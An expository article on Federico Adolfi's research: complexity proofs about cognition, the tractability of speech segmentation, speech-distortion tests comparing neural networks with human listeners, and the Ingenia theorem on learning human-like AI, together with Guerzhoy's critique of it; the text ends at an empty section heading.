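# Federico Adolfi and the computational intractability of learning human-like cognition

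## Who is Federico Adolfi, and how does he study minds and machines?

Federico Adolfi is a computational cognitive scientist who uses mathematical proofs about computing time to study minds, machines and the methods scientists use to explain them. He earned his doctorate at the University of Bristol, where his 2023 thesis combined theoretical computer science, AI and cognitive science. He is now a research scientist at the Ernst Strüngmann Institute for Neuroscience in Frankfurt, which cooperates with the Max Planck Society. Adolfi says on his website that he aims to build models that explain natural and artificial cognition, and to establish the scope and limits of the procedures scientists use to find such explanations.

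Besides asking whether a theory fits the data, as psychologists normally do, Federico Adolfi asks whether any brain, computer or research team could carry out the computation that the theory or method requires. He has asked this about the search for circuits inside trained neural networks and about learning human-like AI from data. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), on which he is third of six authors, addresses the learning problem and is the source of the Ingenia theorem.

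### How computer scientists measure difficulty

Computer scientists measure the complexity of a task by the number of simple operations it takes, as Mole (2025) explains for cognitive scientists in *Computational Complexity*. They care most about how fast that number grows with the size of the input. Finding the tallest of n people takes n − 1 comparisons, and comparing everyone with everyone else takes n(n − 1)/2. Both methods run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. A method that examines every subset of the group must go through 2^n subsets, a number that grows faster than any fixed power of n. For 100 people there are 4,950 pairs but about 1.27 × 10^30 subsets, and a computer that examined a billion subsets a second would need about 40 trillion years. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time for every input,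 and intractable if no method does.

Suppose a host wants to invite as many acquaintances as possible, but no two who have quarrelled. Checking a proposed list of 12 guests is quick, since it contains only 66 pairs. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding the longest such list. The problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe NP-hard problems are intractable, but nobody has proved it.

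They establish such results mostly by reduction, a proof that a fast method for one problem would yield a fast method for another. Suppose the host instead wants the largest group in which everybody already knows everybody else. The host can list every pair of strangers, pretend that each pair has quarrelled, and solve the guest-list problem. The resulting list is the largest group of mutual acquaintances, so a fast method for guest lists would also find such groups quickly. Since finding those groups is NP-hard, the guest-list problem is NP-hard too.

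All of this is worst-case analysis, which judges a problem by its hardest instances and leaves open how hard a particular instance is. A host whose friends all get along can invite everyone. Whole families of instances can also be easy. Suppose the "guests" are requests for a single meeting room, and two requests conflict when their hours overlap. Repeatedly accepting the remaining request that ends earliest and removing those that overlap with it always schedules as many meetings as possible.

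Some problems are hard because of one particular feature. Suppose the host knows that leaving out some k people would end all the quarrels. At least one person in each quarrelling pair has to go, so the host can try both possibilities, move on to a pair that is still quarrelling, and repeat. After k rounds, this produces at most 2^k branches. For k = 10 that is 1,024 branches, whether the host has 50 acquaintances or 5,000, although each branch takes longer when the list is longer. The guest-list problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that a computer can solve it quickly as long as k stays small, however large the input.

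### The tractable cognition thesis

Brains are finite and have to produce behaviour in limited time. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist who later wrote several papers with Adolfi, argued that this constrains psychological theories. In *Tractable Cognition*, van Rooij (2003) stated the thesis that "only tractably computable functions describe cognitive systems". *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (van Rooij, 2008) developed the idea for psychologists. If a theory of a mental capacity requires intractable computation, there is reason to doubt it before anyone runs an experiment.

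How severe the constraint is depends on what counts as tractable. The older reading equates tractability with polynomial time and so rules out every NP-hard function. Van Rooij argued for fixed-parameter tractability instead, since the feature that makes a problem hard may always be small in the inputs people face. *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models* (van Rooij, Evans and colleagues, 2008) points out that many cognitive models, including theories of analogy, are intractable for unrestricted inputs but may become tractable when the inputs are restricted. Theorists then have to find out which restriction makes a model tractable and whether people's actual circumstances satisfy it.

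The evidence for the thesis is suggestive but not uniform. *Tractability and the computational mind*, which reviews studies of categorisation, the processing of meaning and social reasoning, describes several cases in which the polynomial-time reading fails and the fixed-parameter reading holds. In one case of social reasoning, however, the tasks people seemed to find harder were not the ones that are harder according to the theory. The fixed-parameter reading is also harder to refute, because a theorist whose first parameter fails can look for another.

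In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examined three popular proposals for how the mind could be tractable: that it makes the best use of limited resources, that it relies on a toolbox of simple rules, and that it consists of many specialised modules. Each proposal relies on evolution to supply an architecture that runs fast enough. They argue that this moves the problem of intractability to evolution without removing it.

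### Segmentation: a large search space and an easy problem

Speech reaches the ear as a nearly continuous stream, with few pauses between words. Dividing the stream into units is called segmentation, and theories of music perception, memory for events and the understanding of actions also rely on it. Many researchers thought segmentation was computationally hard. David Poeppel, a neuroscientist who has since become a regular co-author of Adolfi's, wrote in 2003 that it was hard for a brain and very hard for a computer. The usual reason given was the number of ways to cut a sequence, so researchers looked for cues in the signal, rhythms in the brain or limits on segment length that would reduce the number of possibilities.

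Adolfi, Wareham and van Rooij used proofs to examine this reasoning in *Computational Complexity of Segmentation* (2022), and published a journal version, *A Computational Complexity Perspective on Segmentation as a Cognitive Subcomputation* (2023). In their definition of the problem, the input is a sequence of N elements and a scoring function F, which gives every possible segment p a positive whole number F(p). The score represents how well a later process, such as word recognition, can use that segment. The output is the segmentation P with the highest total score, V(P) = Σ F(p), summed over the segments in P.

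A sequence of N elements has N − 1 places between neighbours, each of which may or may not have a boundary, so it can be segmented in 2^(N−1) ways. For 30 elements, that is 2^29, or 536,870,912. The number still grows exponentially if segments have a minimum length, a maximum length or both. The proof uses generating functions, which are power series in which the coefficient of x^N counts the permitted segmentations of N elements. For a minimum length a, the function is x^a / (1 − x − x^a). The count grows by a factor of 1/α per added element, where α is the smallest root of the denominator. Adolfi and colleagues show that a root always lies between 0 and 1, so the factor is greater than 1 and the growth is exponential. With a minimum length of two, the factor is about 1.618, compared with 2 when there is no limit.

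| Elements | Segmentations, no limit | Every segment at least 2 long | Every segment at most 2 long | Different possible segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 536,870,912 | 514,229 | 1,346,269 | 465 |
| 60 | about 5.8 × 10^17 | about 9.6 × 10^11 | about 2.5 × 10^12 | 1,830 |

The other half of the result depends on the last column. The number of possible segmentations is enormous, but they are all built from the same small set of N(N + 1)/2 segments. Adolfi and colleagues turn each segment into a point in a graph, weight it by its score, and join two points whenever their segments overlap. A valid segmentation is then a set of points with no two joined, to which no other point can be added without creating an overlap. Finding the best such set is NP-hard for graphs in general, but an earlier theorem provides a polynomial-time method for graphs that represent overlapping stretches along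 a single line. Because segmentation reduces to this easier problem, it can also be solved in polynomial time.

Dynamic programming shows more directly why the problem is easy. It solves small versions of a problem first and reuses the answers. Suppose the best way to cut the first 20 sounds is already known. Any segmentation of 30 sounds that ends with a ten-sound segment should use it, because the score of the last segment does not depend on what came before. To find the best segmentation of all 30, the method compares the 30 possible last segments, adding to each one's score the best total for the sounds before it. It does the same at every earlier position, so it computes 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 segment scores instead of scoring half a billion complete segmentations.

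Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is tractable even without limits on segment length, although the search space is vast and stays exponentially large when such limits are imposed. They do not prove any version hard. They compare the task to finding a needle in a "vast but orderly haystack". Length limits do save dynamic programming some effort, since it can skip the forbidden segments (with a maximum length of five, 30 elements need only 140 scores). Cues and brain rhythms may still matter in hearing, for instance by determining which segments score well, but the need to shrink the search space is no longer a good reason to expect them.

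The theorem assumes that a brain can compute each segment's score quickly, so any real difficulty may lie in evaluating segments, as Adolfi and colleagues suggest. It also assumes that the total is a sum of separate scores, or at least has some comparable structure. If a segmentation's value could depend arbitrarily on the whole arrangement, no shortcut would be available. Adolfi and colleagues also leave open whether the problem stays easy with several simultaneous input streams and overlapping segments.

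Even if an objective is tractable, people may not pursue it. In *Content-agnostic online segmentation as a core operation*, Adolfi, Sun and Poeppel (2025) tested several objectives for dividing speech into words. They used the text of *The Little Prince*, converted into unbroken strings of speech sounds, with 1,499 sentences in English and 1,577 in Chinese. Their program had a dictionary of word forms but no information about grammar or meaning. Rewarding it only for finding dictionary words worked poorly, because it split long words into short ones. Favouring common words made this worse, since common words tend to be short. The best objective combined dictionary membership with how typical a segment's length was among dictionary words, and gave error rates of about 18% in English and 25% in Chinese. These rates measure how well the program found the word boundaries in the text, not how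 closely it resembles a human listener, mistakes included.

### Speech recognition in people and networks

Adolfi's study of speech recognition compares minds and machines experimentally. Two systems can perform a task equally well and still work differently, and one way to find out is to distort the input and see whether they fail under the same conditions. Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) did this in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, published in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2023, using distortions that hearing researchers had been testing on people since the 1950s.

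They tested four trained networks. Deepspeech is a recurrent network, which processes its input step by step and carries information forward. Silero is convolutional and applies the same small filters across the whole signal. Fairseq-S2T and wav2vec 2.0 use transformers, the design behind today's language models. Wav2vec 2.0 works on the raw sound wave and was trained partly on speech without transcripts, while the other three take in a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. All four were trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and got roughly 80% of words right on undistorted recordings that were not in their training data. They scored the networks by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. Because insertions count, it can exceed 100%.

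On several distortions the networks behaved much like people:

- **Reversal.** The experimenters cut speech into short windows and played each backwards. People understand this perfectly for windows of 5 to 50 milliseconds and partly beyond 100, and the networks' error curves followed the same contour.
- **Shuffling.** Scrambling the sound samples within each window does more damage. The networks' performance fell steadily until speech became unrecognisable at windows of about 2 milliseconds, with a similar decline in people.
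- **Changes of speed.** People cope with speech up to three or four times faster or slower than normal, though less and less well, and they lose more from compression than from stretching. The networks showed the same lopsided curve.

The networks also reproduced human patterns for speech blurred into coarse blocks of time and frequency, and for hybrids of speech and noise, although they hadn't been trained on these distortions. This could mean that the demands of recognising speech lead brains and networks to similar solutions. Adolfi and colleagues also offer a more modest explanation: if the useful information in the signal is at particular timescales, any distortion that removes it will impair every listener, regardless of how that listener processes speech.

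Agreement between people and the networks weakened when the researchers replaced half of the signal with silence or loud noise. People do moderately badly when the interruptions are long, recover almost completely at intermediate lengths, and do worst when the interruptions are fairly short. The networks' results varied. Wav2vec 2.0 came closest to the human pattern, though its numbers still differed visibly from the human ones.

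The clearest failure came from repackaging, in which the experimenter cuts speech into windows, speeds up each one and fills the time saved with silence. At three times normal speed, for example, a 250-millisecond window becomes 83 milliseconds of fast speech followed by 167 of silence. People find strongly compressed speech hard to follow, but adding the silences restores much of their comprehension. They do best when the silence roughly makes up for the lost time, and get worse again when there is more. In all four networks, errors rose steadily as the silences grew, with no improvement at the point where people recover. Adolfi and colleagues also tried other compression levels and window sizes, and found no recovery there either.

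They took the human curves from earlier publications and compared their shapes with those of the networks' curves by eye, so the partial matches are open to dispute. This matters less for repackaging, where silence improves people's performance but worsens the networks'.

Researchers disagree about why people recover. One account is that the silences restore acoustic landmarks, such as sudden rises in loudness, that listeners use to find their place. Another is that the silences bring the speech back into step with slow rhythms in the auditory cortex. A third is that the brain analyses sound over short and long windows at once and relies on the long ones when fine detail suffers. The networks lacked the mechanisms these accounts propose. Adolfi and colleagues use the segmentation proofs to offer another explanation for why the networks differ from people: if segmentation is easy, it has many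 workable solutions, so a network need not arrive at the human one.

They also predicted that different training or larger models would not close the gap, and that substantial design changes might be necessary. The experiments do not establish this, because the study neither retrained nor enlarged any of the networks. Its findings are best read as applying to four systems from the early 2020s.

Later work also found differences between people and models that perform well. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023) describes artificial sounds made to produce the same activity in a speech network as a recording of clear speech. When the match was at a late stage of the network, the sounds resembled noise and people mostly couldn't recognise them. In *Incorporating Talker Identity Aids With Improving Speech Recognition in Adversarial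 Environments* (2024), the character error rate of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, reached almost 200% on speech degraded to one or four frequency channels. A model also trained to identify speakers did much better on this speech, which suggests that training can change at least some of these differences.

In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) compared British listeners with wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. According to the University of Zurich, listeners who missed part of a sentence tended to write down a fragment, whereas wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish in the hardest conditions and Whisper was more likely to complete the sentence fluently with wrong words.

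Current systems are far more accurate. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of live dictation, every system made errors on only 0.8 to 2.5% of words in normal speech. On whispered speech, systems from Google, Meta and ElevenLabs got worse by less than one percentage point, while four others left out 26 to 32% of the words. Some of that loss happened before recognition. The error rate of one version of Whisper rose from 1.0% to 42.9% because a separate speech detector discarded the whispering before it reached the model, while another version's rose only from 1.2% to 2.1%. Unlike repackaged speech, though, whispering is a natural way of speaking. These later studies used noise, whispering and reduced sound quality, so they do not settle whether a current recogniser would recover the words when silences are inserted.

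## What does the Ingenia theorem say, and how does its proof work?

The speech experiments compared people with networks that engineers had already trained. The Ingenia theorem is about whether any training method could find a human-like program from examples of human behaviour. Its set-up closely resembles that of an earlier paper on how hard it is to explain a mind.

### Explaining behaviour is hard even with perfect data

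*How hard is cognitive science?* (Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij, 2021) describes an imaginary scientist, Dr. Conjectura, who has an error-free record of the situations a person faced and what the person did in them. Adolfi was not an author of this paper.

Dr. Conjectura wants an explanation that fits the record, either a function, which describes what the mind computes, or an algorithm, which describes how the mind computes it. For example, if the record contains people's choices, Dr. Conjectura might assume that each person assigns a value to every option and picks one whose value reaches some minimum. Dr. Conjectura must then find values and minimums that match the recorded choices, and describe them briefly enough for an article or a book.

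Rich and colleagues prove that if explanations can be any length, no algorithm solves this problem in general. Limiting the length makes the problem computable, because a computer could try every description up to the limit, but the problem is still intractable. This remains true if the mind computes only tractable functions, and even if an explanation has to match only half of the data. Checking a proposed explanation is tractable, so a scientist who found a good one by luck could recognise it. Rich and colleagues conclude that no fixed procedure can produce explanations efficiently, and that cognitive scientists should tolerate many approaches instead of looking for one correct method.

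### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Van Rooij wrote *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) with Adolfi, Rich, de Haan, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest of Radboud University and the computer scientist Antonina Kolokolova. The paper replaces the scientist with an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build human-like AI by machine learning, which means producing a program from examples instead of writing it by hand.

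Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions. She can sample human behaviour at random and without bias, and her data contain no errors or irrelevant details. She may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her program only has to do slightly better than chance, and her probability of finding it only has to be slightly above zero.

She also knows that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues assume computationalism, the view that cognition is, or can be understood as, a form of computation. If a computational process generates human behaviour, at least one algorithm can reproduce it.

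Real engineers have much worse data than Dr. Ingenia does, and it is often taken from the internet without its context. They do not know exactly which situation led to which behaviour, or where one unit of behaviour ends and the next begins. Van Rooij and colleagues cite Adolfi's work on segmentation for this second difficulty. They deliberately gave Dr. Ingenia better conditions because, they reason, if the problem is intractable even for her, it must be at least as hard for anyone working in the real world.

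The formal version of her problem is called AI-by-Learning. It uses these symbols, shown with invented example values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D | The distribution of human behaviour, from which each sample is a situation s paired with a behaviour b | One person's reactions to various events |
| n | The length of a situation's description, in bits | 100 |
| B | All the behaviours that are possible | 8 behaviours |
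| B_s | The behaviours that people might show in situation s | 2 of the 8 |
| K | The maximum length of the program | 1,000,000 bits |
| δ(n) | The minimum probability of finding a good enough program | 0.1 |
| ε(n) | The margin by which the program has to beat chance | 0.05 |

Given K and a way of sampling from D, the task is to find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

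Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

when s is a situation drawn at random from D. The left side is the probability that A responds as a person might. The fraction on the right is the share of all behaviours that are acceptable, which is also the success rate of random guessing. In the example, guessing succeeds 2 times out of 8, or 25% of the time, so a program passes if it responds acceptably 30% of the time. It can be wrong in 70% of situations, and nine out of ten attempts at learning can produce nothing useful.

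The two margins can shrink as situations become more complex, but each must be non-negligible, which means that for large n it stays above 1/n^d for some fixed d. A margin of 1/n² qualifies, but one of 1/2^n shrinks too quickly.

Dr. Ingenia can choose what kind of program to look for, provided that it is at least as expressive as simple neural networks, logical circuits or finite-state machines (devices that follow fixed rules for moving between a limited number of states). The candidate programs can all run in polynomial time, so any difficulty comes from finding a good program rather than running it.

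The Ingenia theorem states that AI-by-Learning is intractable.

### Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof is a reduction from another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a size limit k and a way of sampling pairs (x, y), in which x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. It comes with a promise that one of two cases holds, and the task is to find out which:

- **The perfect case.** Some efficient program M of size at most k always predicts y correctly from x, so Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
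- **The chance case.** For every program M of size at most k, Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

Van Rooij and colleagues write the constant c as δ, but it is unrelated to the δ(n) in AI-by-Learning. The last term in the chance case is tiny, so no program within the size limit does noticeably better than tossing a coin. If c is 0.5, the term is about 0.001 for n = 100 and about one in a million for n = 400.

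Distinguishing a perfect program from a coin toss is difficult when the program isn't given and has to be found. A failed search could mean that no good program exists or that the search missed it, and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with the size limit.

The hardness of this problem follows from a theorem by Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. Ker-I Ko asked in 1991 how hard it is to learn efficient programs, and showed that most of the usual proof techniques could not establish that it is NP-hard. Hirahara found a proof that avoids this barrier.

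In the perfect case of Hirahara's theorem, the program that predicts y can simply check whether a certain selection of the bits in x contains an odd number of ones. Ordinary algebra can quickly find a selection that fits the data, but listing it may take about n bits, one for each position. Hirahara explains that the hard part is deciding whether a small program can do the same job. The result depends on the size limit because even in the chance case, a longer program may predict y perfectly.

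### The reduction, step by step

Suppose that somebody has a learning method that solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. Van Rooij and colleagues show how to use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. With δ(n) = 0.1 and ε(n) = 0.05, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and the matching y as the only acceptable behaviour. There are two possible behaviours, 0 and 1, so guessing succeeds half the time. Set K equal to k.
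2. Run the learning method 50 times, with newly drawn samples each time, and collect the programs it produces.
3. Test each program on 10,000 fresh samples and count its correct answers.
4. Take the program with the highest score. If it got more than 52.5% right, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the perfect case, a program that meets the requirements of AI-by-Learning exists, so each run has at least a 10% probability of finding one that is right at least 55% of the time. The probability that all 50 runs fail is at most 0.9^50, or about 0.005. With 10,000 samples, the typical error in a measured score is about half a percentage point, so a program with a true accuracy of 55% will almost never score below 52.5%. The procedure therefore gives the wrong answer at most about once in 200 times.

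In the chance case no good program exists, so there is no guarantee about what the learning method will do. The procedure can still run the method, stopping it if it takes longer than it would need when a good program exists, and discarding any program larger than size k. The promise ensures that every remaining program has an accuracy of almost exactly 50%. The probability that any of the 50 programs scores above 52.5% by luck is well under one in 5,000.

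The same method works with smaller margins. If n is 100 and both margins are 1/n, or 0.01, the probability that all 500 runs fail is about 0.007. Telling 51% from 50% as reliably as before takes 25 times as many test samples, or 250,000 per program. The numbers of runs and samples grow only polynomially with n. With a margin of 1/2^n, the number of samples would grow exponentially, which is why the definition excludes negligible margins.

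A fast learning method would thus give a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. That problem is NP-hard by Hirahara's theorem, so the method would also give a fast way to solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

The argument works only if the learning method succeeds on whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance instance supplies, even one that has nothing to do with people. Van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance "somewhat unnatural" and say it has no special connection to human cognition. According to Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the full proof in their appendix assumes a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". The main objection to the theorem concerns this assumption.

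The conclusion that AI-by-Learning is intractable also depends on the assumption that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve with a small probability of error. The procedure for Perfect-vs-Chance uses random samples and occasionally gives a wrong answer, and the reductions in Hirahara's theorem are randomised too, so a fast learning method would yield algorithms of this kind for NP problems. Most computer scientists believe the assumption, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that NP-hard problems are intractable.

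### What the authors conclude about AI

Van Rooij and colleagues first use the theorem to argue against the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. They describe building human-like AI as a search through a space of possible programs. Claiming that this search must succeed in practice would require a tractable procedure that provably finds such a program if one exists, and they take the theorem to rule this out. They accept that learning may work for trivially simple situations, where n is small, but expect the necessary time and data to become astronomical as situations approach the complexity of real life. They consider it extremely unlikely that any system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent capacity of it.

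Many existing AI systems nevertheless seem human-like. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that engineers must have produced these systems either with a tractable procedure or by stopping a longer one early, so the systems cannot have solved AI-by-Learning. They conclude that the systems behave unlike people in exponentially many situations and that rigorous tests will expose the differences. Adolfi's speech study is one of the tests they cite. They call these systems decoys because the systems seem human-like without approximating human cognition. Psychologists who use decoys as models of the mind, or as substitutes for human participants, will get a distorted picture of people.

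Van Rooij and colleagues give two reasons why building language, reasoning and perception separately would not avoid the problem. First, each of these capacities already applies to an unlimited range of situations, so they argue that the theorem covers it as well. Second, even if engineers could build approximate versions of all the parts in polynomial time, they could not also assemble them in polynomial time, because that would be a tractable way of building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

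The remaining conclusion is about how to study the mind. Van Rooij and colleagues introduced the name makeism for a view that Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, in *Modern Alchemy*, break down into three claims:

- (a) It is possible to make or remake cognition in a computer.
- (b) Making cognition is enough to explain or understand it.
- (c) Explaining or understanding cognition requires making it.

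All makeists accept (b), and some also accept (c). Van Rooij and colleagues find early signs of the view in the work of Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, who announced in 1957 that "there are now in the world machines that think". Guest and colleagues find it in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1995 proposal that researchers prove they understand a human mechanism by building it.

If the theorem makes (a) false in practice, (b) doesn't help scientists, because they will never have the artificial mind that was supposed to provide the explanation. Someone who still held (c) would have to conclude that nobody can explain cognition. Van Rooij and colleagues reject makeism but keep computationalism. They say many researchers, past and present, have confused the two by assuming that if cognition is computation, engineers can feasibly reproduce it.

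### Using computation without building minds

Van Rooij and colleagues want to return to an older use of AI, as a source of concepts and mathematical tools for psychology. A researcher can describe a mental capacity as a computational problem by specifying the inputs and the outputs the mind should produce for them, without building anything that solves it. Adolfi and colleagues, for example, define segmentation this way.

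A precise definition also lets researchers apply van Rooij's tractable cognition thesis. If a theory is intractable, the theorist can look for the smallest revision that makes it tractable and preserves the original idea. Such a revision may lead to new predictions. If no such revision can be found, the idea itself may be wrong. The requirement applies to the mind that the theory describes, not to scientists' ability to build a working copy of it.

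The same reasoning shows that behaviour alone reveals little about how it is produced. For example, bubble sort orders a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, while insertion sort puts each item into its proper place among those already sorted. Both return the same list, and a brain, a computer, a system of water pipes or a group of people could carry out either one, which already gives eight explanations of the same behaviour. A real mental capacity has far more candidate explanations, so an experiment that compares two or three theories leaves most of them untested. Constraints such as tractability can eliminate some candidates, but van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that these constraints will never reduce the number to one.

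In this programme, researchers can still use computer simulations as thought experiments, for instance to see how damage to a network might affect its behaviour, or whether a proposed mechanism could produce a known effect. Van Rooij and colleagues object only when researchers confuse the simulation with the thing it represents, or treat its results as direct evidence of how real brains work. Wendy Lehnert argued in the 1970s that writing programs to answer questions would help researchers understand how people answer them. Van Rooij and colleagues agree with her that a model's failures can be informative, but reject the suggestion that the way to understand cognition is to reproduce it.

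In an article from Radboud University, van Rooij and Guest compare AI models to tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before anyone knew what caused them. They also warn against automating cognitive science, and Guest adds that relying on AI for theoretical work could trap researchers in existing theories and leave future scientists without the skills to develop new ones. Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij had already advised against replacing scientific thinking with a fixed procedure, because of the 2021 theorems about Dr. Conjectura. Van Rooij and colleagues apply the same advice to building minds as well as explaining them, and accept that progress will be slow.

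## Does the theorem show that human-level AI cannot be learned from data?

Radboud University announced the paper in September 2024. ScienceBlog also ran the announcement, as *Team claims human-level AI is impossible*. In the announcement, van Rooij calls creating AGI with human-level cognition "impossible". Guest adds that natural resources would run out long before anyone had enough computing power to create it by machine learning. In the paper, van Rooij and colleagues are more careful, accepting that human-like AI is possible in principle but arguing that learning it from data is infeasible.

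A thread on the forum Hacker News, *AGI is far from inevitable*, drew 257 comments, many of them hostile. Some commenters objected to the paper's introduction, which links AI to white supremacy and the replacement of women. More relevantly, one argued that people learn language from much less data than AI models do, so such learning must be possible.

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto examined the proof itself. He posted his rebuttal in 2024 and published it in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, where the original paper had appeared.

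### A proof about any distribution

Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of behaviours that people may show in different situations. In the proof, however, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. Guerzhoy objects that nothing in the proof connects D to people.

The proof shows that for every fast learning method there is some distribution on which the method fails, even though a good program exists. The conclusion about AI requires that every fast learning method fail on the distribution of human behaviour in particular. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, accepts that the proof shows that unlearnable functions exist, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, but denies that it shows anything about human-level language in particular.

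Guerzhoy tests the proof by applying it to tasks that computers have already learned. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labelled with what they show. The proof applies unchanged if the photographs are the situations and the labels are the behaviours. It would then imply that labelling ImageNet photographs is unlearnable, but neural networks learned to do this years ago.

The same reasoning would make it intractable to learn to tell dark images from bright ones. Yet a program can tell them apart by averaging pixel brightness and comparing the result with a cut-off. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, a learning method can try all 256 whole-number cut-offs on a thousand labelled images and keep the best.

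Guerzhoy compares learning human behaviour to satisfiability, an NP-hard problem. The input is a list of conditions such as "a is true or b is false", and the task is to find values for the variables that meet every condition. No known method does this quickly for every list. But a list is easy if each condition can be met by making some variable true, because making all the variables true then meets every condition. The NP-hardness of satisfiability does not show that any particular list is hard, and the Ingenia theorem likewise does not show that human behaviour is hard to learn.

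It is also hard to call the learning of a single distribution intractable. A problem is tractable if a fast method for solving it exists, even if nobody knows that method. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a good enough program exists, so there is a fast "learning method" that ignores the data and prints that program, although nobody knows how to write this method.

Allowing D to be the behaviour of any one living person makes little difference. A method could contain a suitable program for each of about eight billion people and test every program on the data. The number of programs would not grow with the complexity of the situations. A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable would need an unlimited family of possible human-like distributions, which van Rooij and colleagues do not specify.

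### Does the theorem give a lower bound?

Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because Dr. Ingenia works under better conditions than real engineers do.

Those conditions do make her task easier for any given distribution. But the formal problem also requires a method that works for every distribution, which makes her task harder than that of real engineers, who only need one that works for human behaviour. The difficulty of the formal problem is therefore not a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one.

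The guest-list problem has the same structure. A host who knows exactly who has quarrelled with whom still faces an NP-hard problem. An office manager scheduling one meeting room has a much easier problem, even with worse data, such as a few illegible request forms, because each request is an interval on a single timeline.

Even a proof about human behaviour would leave open how long learning takes in practice, because an exponential running time can still be manageable for the situations people actually face. For example, a method that takes 2^(n/1000) steps is exponential, but it needs only 1,024 steps when n = 10,000. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern similarly objects to the broader argument that complexity theory will keep AI weak. He points out that such arguments ignore constant factors and additional resources, and that a small advantage in intelligence can have large effects.

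### Could the proof be repaired?

The most direct way to repair the proof would be to use only human-like distributions in the reduction. The reduction would then have to turn every instance of Perfect-vs-Chance into a problem of learning something that could be human behaviour. This requires a mathematical definition of "human-like", and Guerzhoy considers the lack of one a fundamental barrier.

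Guerzhoy suggests one possible standard for language, which is that people, including experts, cannot distinguish a system's language from a person's in any context. This standard can be used to judge a finished system, but it does not specify which distributions a learning method might have to handle, which the proof requires.

A defender of the theorem could point out that people can, in principle, compute any computable function with pen and paper, as van Rooij and colleagues note. Someone could therefore reply to every message in a code that nobody can predict without the key. If cryptographers are right that such codes exist, no fast method can learn this human behaviour from examples.

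If the situation includes the key, an AI system can read the key and the instructions just as a person can, so it only has to learn to follow instructions. If the key is secret, the system will fail, but so will any person who doesn't know it. It would therefore be odd to call the system unlike a human because it failed.

Another repair would be to base the argument on some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that it is unclear how to define that part. Even with a suitable definition, the theorem would not follow, because AI-by-Learning measures success over all situations together. Suppose that every situation has two possible responses, one of them acceptable, and that 10% of situations involve secret codes. A program that guesses on those and is right 60% of the time on the rest has an overall accuracy of 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 60% = 59%, which is far enough above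 chance to meet the AI-by-Learning criterion. Unlearnable behaviour in some situations would rule out a perfect imitation of people, but van Rooij and colleagues claim that even a very poor one is infeasible.

Any repair also has to account for inductive bias, the built-in preferences that make a learning method good at some kinds of pattern and poor at others. Many image networks, for example, detect patterns among neighbouring pixels first, which helps with photographs but would be useless with shuffled pixels. The theorem covers all learning methods by assuming the worst distribution for each one. For a claim about human behaviour, the distribution is fixed, and Guerzhoy argues that the result then depends on how well a particular method's biases suit that distribution.

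Guerzhoy suggests that van Rooij and colleagues may be thinking of language models as similar to n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^12 possible three-word sequences and 10^20 possible five-word sequences, so a model that had to be trained on every sequence would need an impossible amount of text. A neural network does not need every sequence, because once it has learned that "cat" and "dog" occur in similar contexts, it can use sentences about cats to predict sentences about dogs.

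segyges, in *Counting arguments and AI*, makes a related criticism on a personal blog. General results about the difficulty of optimisation would matter in practice if the problems people want to solve were a random selection from all possible problems. Real problems resemble one another, so techniques that work on one often work on others. The Ingenia theorem is about worst cases and not random ones, but the reply applies to both, since human behaviour need not be either.

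None of this proves that human-like AI can be learned from data. Someone may still show that human behaviour contains patterns that every feasible method would miss. Showing this would require a theory of human behaviour precise enough to reason about mathematically, and Guerzhoy thinks cognitive science is not developed enough to provide one.

### The argument from human origins

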